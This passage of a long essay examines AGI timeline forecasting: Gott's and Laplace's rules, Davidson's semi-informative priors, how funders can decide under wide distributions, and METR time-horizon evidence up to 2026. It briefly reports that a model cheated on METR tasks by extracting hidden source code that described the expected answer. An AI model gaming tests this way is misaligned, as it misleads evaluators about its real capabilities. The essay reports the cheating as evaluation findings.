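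Gott's rule gives something that is *n* years old an even chance of reaching 2*n*. Suppose things of some kind come into existence at a steady rate, and an observer meets one at age *n*. The chance that it will reach 2*n* is the share of *n*-year-old things of that kind that do, which depends only on how long such things live. That share is one half at every age only if the number of things with a lifetime of *T* falls in proportion to 1/*T*². The random timing of the observer's visit can't give dogs or AI research that distribution of lifetimes. Gott's rule is right on average over all the moments at which someone might ask, but a forecaster in 2013 knew which moment she was at.

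This criticism weakens forecasts of AGI less than forecasts about dogs, because nobody in 2013 had comparable records for AGI. But a forecaster who thinks a problem this hard should take at least a century has some idea of the timescale, so she should no longer use the rule.

Ord derives the heavy tail from uncertainty about the value of a constant hazard rate, so his defence needs no assumption about random visits. A critic therefore can't dismiss the tail by pointing out that AGI does not get harder to build as the years pass.

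Ord also distinguishes a pattern in observed lifetimes from a pattern in somebody's estimates. Researchers can test a pattern in lifetimes by collecting data, as Gott did with plays and world leaders. A pattern in estimates, Ord writes, "isn't really open to experimental refutation", and the better question is which priors, models and evidence produce it. People will build the first AGI only once, so the heavy tail for its arrival date can exist only in the estimates, and Gott's success with Broadway plays doesn't test a forecast about AGI. Ord's defence still depends on his starting assumption of equal weights on the possible hazard rates.

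### Choosing the chance of success in the first year

Davidson objected to that assumption in its Laplacian form because Laplace's rule gives every unprecedented event a starting probability of 50%. He says in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his longer report, that the rule would make the same predictions about "building a ladder to the moon" and "touching a goat". He also imagines someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for about another month. He argues that the rule is reasonable only when a thing's past duration is the main reason to expect it to continue.

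The fault becomes obvious when a forecaster uses the evidence to choose the starting date. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of *N* failures in a row is 1/(*N* + 1). A forecaster who counted from 1956 should have given a 1/58 chance to 57 years without AGI, while one who counted from 2008 should have given a 1/6 chance to five. The record favours the 2008 start by a factor of nearly ten, and with it the forecast of an 86% chance by 2043. It does so only because the rule makes early success likely, so the best starting date is whichever leaves the fewest failures.

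Davidson fixed this by choosing the chance of success in the first year, which he called the first-trial probability. If that is 1/*m*, the chance of success in the next year after *N* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *m*). Laplace's rule is the case where *m* is 2. The chance of success within the next *t* years is *t*/(*N* + *m* − 1 + *t*). For a forecaster in 2013 who counts from 1956, this gives the following figures.

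| First-trial probability | AGI within 30 years | AGI after more than 100 years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 34% | 37% | 58 years |
| 1/100 | 16% | 61% | 156 years |
| 1/300 | 8% | 78% | 356 years |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 91% | 1,056 years |

Davidson preferred a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and would have picked about 1/300 if he had to choose one number. At 1/300, a forecaster is 78% sure of a wait longer than a century, which is above the limit Muehlhauser set in 2013 for confidence in a late date. She exceeds that limit by correcting only the most obvious mistake in the simple prior. At 1/1000, her confidence is close to Aaronson's.

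To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of past cases. He gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. One example is the atomic bomb, which existed by 1945 even though physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930. Based on such cases, he wanted to give AGI at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or more. He admitted that his list of examples was selective.

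Davidson derived an upper bound from technologies that transformed work and society. He counted two such transformations in human history, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. After allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, he estimated the chance of another in 1957 at between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one way such a transformation could happen, so its chance should be no higher, and he settled on a ceiling of 1/100. He gave little weight to comparisons with other exciting technologies now in development, and least to comparisons with famous mathematical conjectures, because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

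These comparisons are evidence of a kind, while Laplace's equal weights are only an assumption. But the years of failure change the result very little. From 1956 to 2020 they reduce Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but a starting chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was a reason to keep its chance by 2036 below about 15%, but not a reason to go below 5%. Anyone who went lower must have expected from the start that AGI would take centuries, or be using other evidence, such as the weakness of existing systems.

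### Researchers and computing power

A calendar year is also a questionable measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting growth in the number of researchers and in the computation used for the largest AI systems.

He treated each 4% increase in AI researchers as one attempt, equivalent to a calendar year, because a typical research field grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI papers had been growing by 11% a year, which meant between two and three attempts annually. He also assumed that 5% more computing power helps about as much as 1% more researchers, a ratio suggested by an OpenAI study of image classification, so a 20% increase in computing power counted as one attempt.

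Counting in percentages assumes that each additional researcher matters less as the field grows. Davidson preferred this because he did not know even roughly how much total effort AGI would need. The choice has a large effect. When he kept Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 and counted each year of work by each researcher as a separate attempt, he got a 71% chance of AGI by 2036.

With his own first-trial probabilities, he got these chances of AGI by 2036:

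| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around 2000. Starting in 2000 adds only three points in the top row, because the earlier failures barely change the estimate of a forecaster who begins with a low chance. Starting very early doesn't matter much either. Davidson tried 5000 BC, giving ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then, and found that this could lower a high estimate to about 5% but not far below it.

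He then combined the methods. In his central case, he gave 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting attempts and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then reduced the weight of the versions that had given AGI by 2020 the highest probability. In 2021 this gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He acknowledged that he had set the weights by intuition.

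He had also deliberately left out evidence about how good AI systems were or how fast they were improving, which he thought made his figures for the next few years too high. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2028 would roughly halve his figure for 2036.

### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy had asked academics to review a draft, in which the central estimate was about 7%. Robin Hanson began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about papers that make readers search the text for key assumptions. He also feared that the framework left out too many important details. If the true distribution is a lump some way in the future, and the model is a curve that falls from the start, the two may have similar medians but give early dates very different probabilities. Hanson therefore trusted such a model more for medians than for small chances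 of early arrival, which were Davidson's main results.

The objection applies even more strongly to Fallenstein and Mennen, whose case for short-term strategies came from the early part of their curve. Davidson partly answered it by building versions of his model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, so that success is very unlikely in the first years. After a few decades, the yearly chance in these versions was within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because for all anyone knew only one step remained. This helps if the forecaster has no idea how many steps are left, but someone who can see that several remain should side with Hanson.

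The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the draft's 7.3% was far too precise for such a vague question and such subjective inputs, and that a wider range was appropriate. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen but would not have bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors Davidson had missed, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from getting AGI first. He also objected to summing up such deep uncertainty in a single probability, and would have preferred a set of distributions with a weight on each.

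Davidson accepted that his report was only one perspective and probably left out unknown factors. The figures in the table above range from 1.5% to 28%, though all use the same record of failure up to 2020. The differences come from assumptions about how hard AGI looked at the beginning, what counts as an attempt and how fast research will grow. Davidson stated those assumptions openly, so a critic can dispute each one, which is harder with Laplace's rule.

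### What a forecaster should think if AGI does not come

The shape of a timeline also affects how a forecaster reacts to decades without AGI. Suppose the three forecasters from earlier whose median date in 2013 was 2063 each add a 10% chance that nobody will ever build AGI. The table shows the chance each should give to AGI ever arriving if it has not arrived by a given year.

| No AGI by | Bell curve | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate |
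|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| 2063 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2093 | 17% | 75% | 78% |
| 2113 | 0.4% | 69% | 75% |
| 2513 | practically zero | 0.9% | 45% |

The forecaster with the bell curve learns little before 2063, then quickly lowers her probability that AGI will ever come, because nearly all the dates she thought possible have passed. In 2093 she thinks AGI will probably never come, but if it does, it will most likely be within about four years. In the same year, the forecaster with the heavy tail still gives a 78% chance that AGI will come eventually. Decades of failure have mainly made her expect it later, and her median further wait, if it comes at all, has grown to 130 years.

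A critic could complain that the heavy-tailed forecaster can never be proved wrong, since she can always say that AGI will take longer. This is partly fair, because no wait within a human lifetime would count much against her forecast. But what the bell curve implies in 2093 is hard to take seriously, because most people who had believed in it would decide that they had been wrong about the timescale before they decided that AGI was impossible.

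To reason that way, they must have had some doubt about the bell curve from the start. Suppose a forecaster in 2013 is 95% sure that the bell curve is the right timeline and gives the heavy-tailed one the other 5%, leaving aside the chance that AGI never comes. If AGI has not arrived by 2093, she should give the heavy-tailed timeline 47%, and by 2113 about 98%. She still has to choose how much doubt to start with, but even a little gives her forecast a heavy tail.

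## Whether a wide distribution can guide a decision

Muehlhauser wrote in a 2013 essay for MIRI that early and late dates for AI have "wildly different policy implications", because safety work that is urgent if AI is 20 years away can wait if AI is 200 years away. The distributions that he and other MIRI writers defended give substantial probability to both dates, so a critic can complain that they don't help anyone decide whether to start the work now or wait.

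The complaint is more serious because nobody in 2013 could establish the probabilities. A funder who knew that AI had exactly a 34% chance of arriving within 30 years could plan for it as an insurer plans for fires. But the Pareto formula gave anything from 11% to 70%, depending on the starting date, and Muehlhauser's limit on confidence allowed any figure below 70%. If a project is worth funding at 40% but not at 20%, the advice to be very uncertain does not settle whether to fund it.

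### Deciding without a date

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in their 2012 chapter that uncertainty is not a "get out of prediction free" card. A foundation that declines to forecast still has to decide whether to fund AI safety research. If it funds the research, it is assuming that AI might come soon enough for the research to matter, and if it doesn't, it is assuming that AI probably won't. It usually makes whichever assumption fits what it was already doing.

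Nobody can avoid forecasting, and a wide forecast can help because it can rank projects just as a narrow one can. The funder multiplies each project's payoff by the chance that AI arrives when the project would help, and picks the project with the highest result. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord gives the simpler case of a mayor who learns that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also think it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but that doesn't entitle her to assume it will.

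Some decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a research programme is worth funding if AI has at least a 5% chance of arriving within 30 years. Starting dates that give 11% and 70% then lead to the same decision, and so does Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300, which gives 8%. The funder would refuse only under a more pessimistic assumption, such as 1/1000, which gives 3%. If the programme were worth funding only above 40%, the decision would depend on the starting date, and the critic would be right.

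The published predictions range over about a century. In a passage that GiveWell (2015) quoted, Grace wrote that this range suggests many individual predictions are wrong, "though not that the aggregate distribution is uninformative". A funder doesn't need to know which forecaster is right if most of the forecasts would support the same grant.

### Two projects and one median

Fallenstein and Mennen claimed that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median. In the passage that MIRI quoted, they wrote that this holds "in general".

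Suppose a funder in 2013 can afford one of two projects. The quick project takes five years and relies on current technology, so it helps only if AI arrives between five and 30 years from now. The slow project takes 40 years and helps if AI arrives at any time after that. She is considering two distributions for AI's arrival, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, both with a median of 57 years.

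With the Pareto distribution, the quick project has a 26% chance of helping and the slow project a 59% chance, so the quick project is the better choice if its payoff is more than 2.2 times as large. With the bell curve, the chances are 8% and 80%, and the quick project needs a payoff about 9.6 times as large. If its payoff is five times as large, the funder should choose the quick project under the Pareto distribution and the slow project under the bell curve, even though both distributions have the same median date.

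The size of this difference depends on which distributions she compares.

| Timeline with a median of 57 years | Quick project helps | Slow project helps | Payoff ratio the quick project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 26% | 59% | 2.2 |
| Constant hazard rate | 25% | 61% | 2.5 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation of a factor of 2 | 18% | 70% | 3.9 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 40 years | 15% | 66% | 4.3 |
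| Bell curve, standard deviation 30 years | 14% | 71% | 5.0 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 20 years | 8% | 80% | 9.6 |

Doubling the standard deviation of the bell curve from 20 to 40 years more than halves the payoff ratio the quick project needs. But the wider curve gives an 8% probability that AGI arrived before 2013, which was already known to be false. Widening it further puts even more probability in the past, so the required ratio never falls much below 4.3. Fallenstein and Mennen's claim therefore holds against any ordinary bell curve with this median, but the Pareto distribution's advantage shrinks from a factor of about four to about two.

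As with the timelines compared earlier, most of the quick project's advantage comes from giving up the bell curve rather than from the heavy tail. A constant hazard rate favours the quick project almost as much as the Pareto distribution does. The log-normal curve has a heavy tail but favours the quick project much less, because it puts little probability on the next ten or fifteen years.

The tail matters more if the slow project's results go out of date. Suppose they help only if AI arrives between 40 and 150 years from now. The chance of that is 31% with the Pareto distribution, 45% with the constant hazard rate and 80% with the narrowest bell curve. The Pareto chance is lowest because that distribution spreads much of its later probability over centuries for which nobody in 2013 could usefully prepare. Under this assumption, the quick project needs a payoff only 1.2 times the slow project's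 with the Pareto distribution, 1.8 times with the constant hazard rate and 9.6 times with the bell curve.

The exponent also has a large effect. For a funder who counts from 1956, an exponent of 2 makes the quick project the better choice even if its payoff is slightly smaller than the slow project's. With an exponent of 1/2, the quick project's payoff must be five times as large as the slow project's. These distributions have medians of 24 and 171 years, so they don't contradict Fallenstein and Mennen, who compared distributions with the same median. But the funder doesn't know the median either, and if she is as ignorant as their argument assumes, she has to choose between projects without knowing which of these exponents to use.

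### The wait between taxiing and takeoff

The example treats the Pareto distribution as a forecast of AGI, but Fallenstein and Mennen applied theirs to the time to taxi, the time until researchers get a clear idea of how much progress remains. Suppose AGI always arrives 20 years after that point. The quick project then helps only if taxiing starts within ten years, which has a 15% chance, while the slow project helps if taxiing starts after more than 20 years, which has a 74% chance. The quick project now needs a payoff five times as large as the slow project's, instead of 2.2 times. If the last stage took 30 years or more, the quick project could not help.

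After this change, the Pareto distribution still favours quick work far more than a bell curve does. The median wait for AGI is now 77 years, and under a bell curve centred there with a standard deviation of 20 years, the quick project would need a payoff about a hundred times as large. So a funder could accept this comparison and still decide against the quick project.

For some kinds of work, the deadline may be the start of taxiing. Once researchers can see how far away AGI is, governments and companies will probably spend heavily on it, and a small organisation that hoped to set the field's priorities may lose its chance. Its staff should use the distribution over the time until taxiing starts, without adding 20 years. A funder needs to know the last date at which her project can still make a difference, which may vary by project.

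### Acting through the fog

In 2013 Muehlhauser asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to make the best case he could for an objection to MIRI's mission, that even if AI is fairly likely to arrive after 2050, it is doubtful that anyone can tell so early how to prepare for it. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Sinick 2013) quotes an email in which Muehlhauser explained the worry that an action aimed at a specific distant event might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If so, MIRI's mathematical research on safe AI was unlikely to help, and people should instead try to make society better at handling crises in general, for instance by improving decision-making institutions.

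The two planned to look at cases where people had acted on predictions about events ten or more years ahead. The cases included the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts in about 1935 to keep his atomic bomb patent secret from Germany, the 1975 Asilomar conference that set safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, and China's one-child policy. Readers suggested others, such as the bunkers Albania built against an invasion that never came. One reader warned that many such cases are famous because the prediction was good or the action had a large effect, so a count of successes and failures would mean very little.

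Another reader said this "fog of the future" kept them from taking MIRI more seriously. They might reconsider if someone showed, with high confidence, that research could cut the risk of human extinction from AI from 10% to 1%. A third reader thought this was far too much to ask. Tracking asteroids had cost roughly $100 million and removed at most a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At the same price per unit of risk, removing a 9% risk would be worth $9 trillion.

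The asteroid comparison is a good answer to someone who sets the threshold for action too high. It is a weaker answer to the reader it was addressed to, who then explained that they weren't confident enough that anything they did would change the risk in a known direction. A probability distribution over dates can't give them that confidence by itself.

But the distribution does affect how well present knowledge can guide a decision. A participant in the same discussion nearly shared these doubts, but would have reconsidered given a non-negligible chance of AGI within 20 years. The Pareto distribution counted from 1956 puts that chance at 26%. Muehlhauser's question to Sinick was about an arrival in the second half of the century, but a wide distribution also includes much earlier dates, for which present knowledge is a better guide.

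Suppose that a targeted action's chance of having its intended effect halves every ten years. The funder can find the chance that it works when AI arrives by averaging 2^(−*t*/10) over the possible waits *t*. With the bell curve centred on 57 years and a standard deviation of 20, that chance is about 5%. With the Pareto distribution it is about 18%, and 94% of that comes from arrivals within 30 years. The halving time is invented, but any steady loss of effectiveness favours work targeted at early dates. The objection is therefore much stronger against detailed plans for 2080 than against detailed plans for 2030.

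### What a better forecast would be worth

Muehlhauser's essay also treats wide uncertainty as a reason to look for better forecasts, because he thought the date of AI had a high value of information. If the slow project in the two-project example has a payoff of 1 and the quick project a payoff of 3, then with the Pareto distribution the quick project is worth 0.79 on average (3 × 26%) and the slow one 0.59, so the funder chooses the quick project. If she could learn the date first, she would always choose the right project, and her average payoff would rise by 0.59, to 1.38. With the narrow bell curve she would choose the slow project, and learning the date would add only 0.25, less than half as much.

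Nobody could tell her the arrival date. Suppose instead that a study predicts only whether AI will arrive within 30 years, and is right 80% of the time. With the Pareto distribution, that study is worth 0.31. If it is right 60% of the time, it is worth 0.04, because its answer barely changes how the two projects compare. Muehlhauser had good reason to call the question important, but his review suggested that the surveys and trends of 2013 resembled the less accurate study.

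He hoped that forecasting could improve. He passed on Horowitz and Tetlock's recommendation to describe scenarios with "clear diagnostic signposts", so that policymakers can tell whether they are moving towards or away from a scenario. A funder with good signposts can start one project and switch to the other when she passes a signpost. He also mentioned Tetlock's proposal that opposing camps agree in advance on a test and on how far each should change its mind depending on the result. Such an agreement could have helped Aaronson and Yudkowsky in 2009, when they found that they had no way to judge whether AI had reached the level of an ant.

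Yudkowsky was less interested in the date, and had told a reader that trying to time an intelligence explosion was "a huge distraction". His 2013 report is mainly about what happens once AI can improve itself. In *New report*, the post announcing it, he said that the open questions about how much an AI would gain from improving itself "seem highly relevant to policy choices". If an AI could improve itself very quickly, people would need to solve the safety problems beforehand, whether it arrived in 2035 or 2080. On this view, knowing the date would help little because most of the important work would be the same.

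The reader he was answering disagreed. According to this reader, Yudkowsky had sometimes said that the date affected how he divided resources between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, the organisation that had taken over MIRI's work on teaching rationality. If so, the date was relevant to that decision. A later arrival presumably strengthens the case for training people over immediate safety research, because they need years to put their training to use.

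### Ord's case for planning with broad timelines

Ord's 2026 essay is mostly about how to plan with a wide distribution. He argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should make everyone's distribution broad, because anyone with a narrow range must believe that many equally informed people see things less clearly. He adds that many of those people also have broad distributions, including some whom the public associates with a single year.

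His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord took this to mean a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

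Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were badly wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years. He warns policymakers against picking whichever date in such a range suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He thinks it probably won't clear until the events are under way, when only crude responses will be possible.

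This is a disagreement with Fallenstein and Mennen, whose comparison with a taxiing plane implies a period in which people can see how far away AGI is. A funder could sensibly save much of her money for that period if it lasts 20 years, but saving the money would be a mistake if the period lasts a few months or never comes. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* discusses another argument for delay, which is that AGI is so far off that nobody can do productive work on it yet. The essay responds with published lists of problems that researchers could already work on. These lists show that there is work to do, but not that doing it early is better than doing it late.

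Ord argues that if transformative AI arrives late, the world may be very different by then. By 2035, for example, other companies may lead the field, the core technology may have changed, and China may have its own advanced chip industry. He therefore thinks people should be less keen on plans that depend on today's governments and companies, and more open to plans that would not work yet.

The other lesson is that slow projects may have time to produce results. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book on the subject, since a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Projects like Giving What We Can also need time to grow. Ord started that charity with the philosopher William MacAskill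 in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

The loss was even smaller in 2013 for someone who used the Pareto distribution counted from 1956. Under that distribution, a five-year project had an 8% chance of finishing too late, and a ten-year project had a 15% chance. Fallenstein and Mennen's emphasis on short-term strategies was therefore hardly a reason to avoid projects of five or ten years, and counted mainly against projects that would take several decades.

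One reader of Ord's essay agreed that the distribution should be wide but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. The reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The reader argued that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less would have changed. Work aimed at an early arrival would usually still be useful if arrival came late, while work aimed at a late arrival would less often be useful if it came early. If Ord's book had a 50% chance of being too late, it would lose half its value instead of a fifth, so much of this dispute is about the probabilities for the next five years.

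Ord thinks that governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that professionals who already work on AI risk may be neglecting a late one. He admits he can't be sure, because nobody can easily see everything they are working on. Another reader doubted that these professionals were well prepared for an early date. This reader complained that most research on problems other than controlling AI never addresses how anyone would solve them if AI arrived soon, and that too few people were trying to delay AI's arrival.

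Another critic objected to the milestone because AI might double the rate of progress well before or after it became able to take over the world, and people could argue for years about whether either had happened. Ord accepted that his definition was vague but replied that he wanted to forecast the date by which people must have had their effect. With a precise milestone, such as AI being able to do 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to work out how long before or after the milestone that deadline fell. Fallenstein and Mennen's readers face the same problem when they turn a time to taxi into a deadline for a project.

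### Dividing the work between early and late dates

Preparing for a less likely arrival date can do more good than preparing for the most likely one. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early and a 75% chance of arriving late, but an hour of work does four times as much good if it arrives early. An hour spent on the early case then does 1 unit of good on average (25% × 4), compared with 0.75 units for the late case (75% × 1). Writers on AI risk use the term "leverage" for the amount of good a unit of work would do in a given case.

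A common reason to expect work on early AI to have more leverage is that nobody will get another chance to prepare for it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* argues on this basis that people may be investing too little in preparing for early AI, even though an early arrival is relatively unlikely. The argument works best for tasks that people can postpone without loss. It is weaker for a new research field or a movement, because these grow slowly. If a field doubles in size every five years, starting it ten years later makes it a quarter of the size it would otherwise have been at every later date.

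In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the assumption that leverage is higher if AGI arrives early. If AI doesn't fully automate AI research until around 2045, they expect people working on safety to have had 20 more years to gather money and understand the problem. AI would probably improve more slowly after that point, and people might be able to use large amounts of AI labour to help with safety. However, the money might be hard to spend well if the field is crowded or the leading developers are in China, which would reduce leverage at later dates.

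The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, adds that the comparison depends on how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which may differ between early and late arrival. It acknowledges that many strategies help across a range of dates. For example, research aimed at an early arrival builds a community that can move to other problems if AI comes later. But it doesn't consider this true of everything that would be valuable if AI came late.

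A funder should divide her money between the projects when each extra million spent on a project does less good than the one before. If every million did the same good, she should give everything to the project with the highest expected payoff. Suppose that quadrupling the money spent on either project only doubles its payoff, and that the quick project's payoff is again three times the slow one's for the same spending. With the Pareto distribution, she should give about 65% to the quick project and 35% to the slow one. With the narrow bell curve, she should give 9% to the quick project and 91% to the slow one.

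Planners can use a distribution that includes both 20 and 200 years to decide what share of work should go to preparing for each. This is the most direct answer to the complaint that such a distribution doesn't single out either one. The shares are only as good as the probabilities and payoffs behind them, and the payoffs are at least as hard to estimate as the dates.

One person can rarely divide a career in this way, but a group can divide its members' work. In the example, if other funders had already given 80% of the money to the quick project, a newcomer should give to the slow one, even though she thinks the quick one deserves more in total. Ord and his critics could agree about every probability and still give different advice, because they disagree about what other people are already doing.

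### Decisions that depend on the date

The table shows the chance that matters for each of four decisions made in 2013, using three of the timelines with a median wait of 57 years. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 20 years.

| Decision | Chance that matters | Bell curve | Constant hazard rate | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a book that takes five years to have an effect | AI takes more than 5 years | over 99% | 94% | 92% |
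| Start a project that takes 30 years | AI takes more than 30 years | 91% | 69% | 66% |
| Prepare an emergency plan for the next decade | AI arrives within 10 years | 1% | 11% | 15% |
| Set up a fund to be spent after 200 years | AI takes more than 200 years | practically zero | 9% | 22% |

The book is a reasonable project under all three timelines, if it is worth writing at all. The same goes for training researchers for a few years or improving how governments handle crises, since both would be useful over a wide range of dates. Small changes in the median also matter little. With a constant hazard rate, moving the median from 50 to 52 years lowers the chance of AI within 30 years from 34% to 33%. Asking which projects would have proved useful if AI arrived in a particular year is usually more helpful than arguing over two nearby medians.

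The emergency plan and the fund depend much more on the choice of distribution. The chance of needing the plan is about fifteen times as high with the Pareto distribution as with the bell curve. A cheap plan may be worth having even at 1%, but one that requires a company to stop profitable research might not be worth it at 15%. The fund is the only one of the four decisions for which the heavy tail makes much difference. A donor would also have to believe that an institution could survive for two centuries and still spend the money as intended.

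Decisions about what to tell the public also depend on the date. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo summed up his forecast as "4 years", almost everyone would take him to mean three to five years. If that time passed without incident, they might dismiss him and others who warn about AI. Ord prefers to tell a policymaker that AI could arrive anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range.

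## How the arguments stand against events up to 2026

Muehlhauser's limit applied to people with the evidence available in 2013, so later events can't refute it, but they can be weak evidence for one full timeline over another. The table uses the three earlier timelines with a median of 2063. It also uses a log-normal timeline with a median wait of 3,000 years, based on one reading of Aaronson's 2009 remark.

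| Timeline held in 2013 | No AGI before 2027 | AGI arrives in 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 99% | 0.6% |
| Constant hazard rate | 82% | 3.4% |
| Falling hazard rate | 78% | 3.5% |
| Log-normal, median 3,000 years | 99% | 0.2% |

By late 2026 nobody had clearly built human-level AI, as all four forecasters had thought most likely. An arrival in the next three years would favour the falling hazard rate over the bell curve by a factor of about six, and over the Aaronson timeline by about fourteen. But a constant hazard rate would fit such an arrival almost as well, so only a very long wait could show whether Fallenstein and Mennen were right about the heavy tail.

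Their formula also gives an awkward forecast today if it is applied directly to AGI. A forecaster who counted from 1956 with an exponent of 1 would have put the median date at 2070 in 2013. After 70 years without AGI, she would now put it at 2096, and her chance of AGI before 2043 would have fallen from 34% to 20%. Many people who follow AI closely now expect AGI sooner than they did, because they have seen what AI systems can do. The formula ignores that evidence, of which there was far less in 2013.

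### METR's task lengths as a measure of progress

In his essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser wanted a measure that rose predictably and would robustly imply the arrival of AI once it reached a certain level. The best-known candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, pays skilled people to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

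Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure with colleagues at METR, found a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They estimated that the best systems' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

After METR (2026) revised its estimates and added more tasks, the post *METR Time Horizons* put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its median estimate, based on that rate, was three years to AGI, but it forecast slower growth once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing spending.

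METR has had trouble keeping up with this growth. Its *February 2026 progress report* states that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

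In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using new tasks, some of them much longer or more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential growth on some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

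So the measure has risen fairly predictably, at least on tasks with checkable answers. It is harder to say which level would mean that human-level AI had arrived. If the level is a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours, reaching it from 16 hours would take seven doublings. That is about four years at the older pace, or a little over two at a doubling every four months. The uncertainty about the pace is small compared with the ranges given in 2013. If forecasters knew that a working year was the right level, they would have what Muehlhauser was looking for.

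In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) considered METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate programming. Kokotajlo had assumed that this required a three-year horizon at an 80% success rate, but he cut the requirement to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed not knowing the required horizon as a major weakness of the method, and thought it possible that no finite horizon was enough.

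METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can automate all jobs. Its human testers know little about a project beforehand, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. Its tasks are mostly about software, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to vary over several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

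In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used data from inside AI companies to try to measure how far AI systems fell short of METR's trend. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, he calculated that the systems succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's trend gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. People had expected a gap of up to tenfold, since an expert in a particular field can be much faster than METR's testers. Naam also found that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

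A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so the slower growth matters more to a forecast than the gap itself. The evidence on growth is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length they could manage at that success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is roughly METR's older pace. This result and the slower growth can both be true if agents have become much better at long tasks but persistently fail some short ones.

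### What sped research up and what slowed it down

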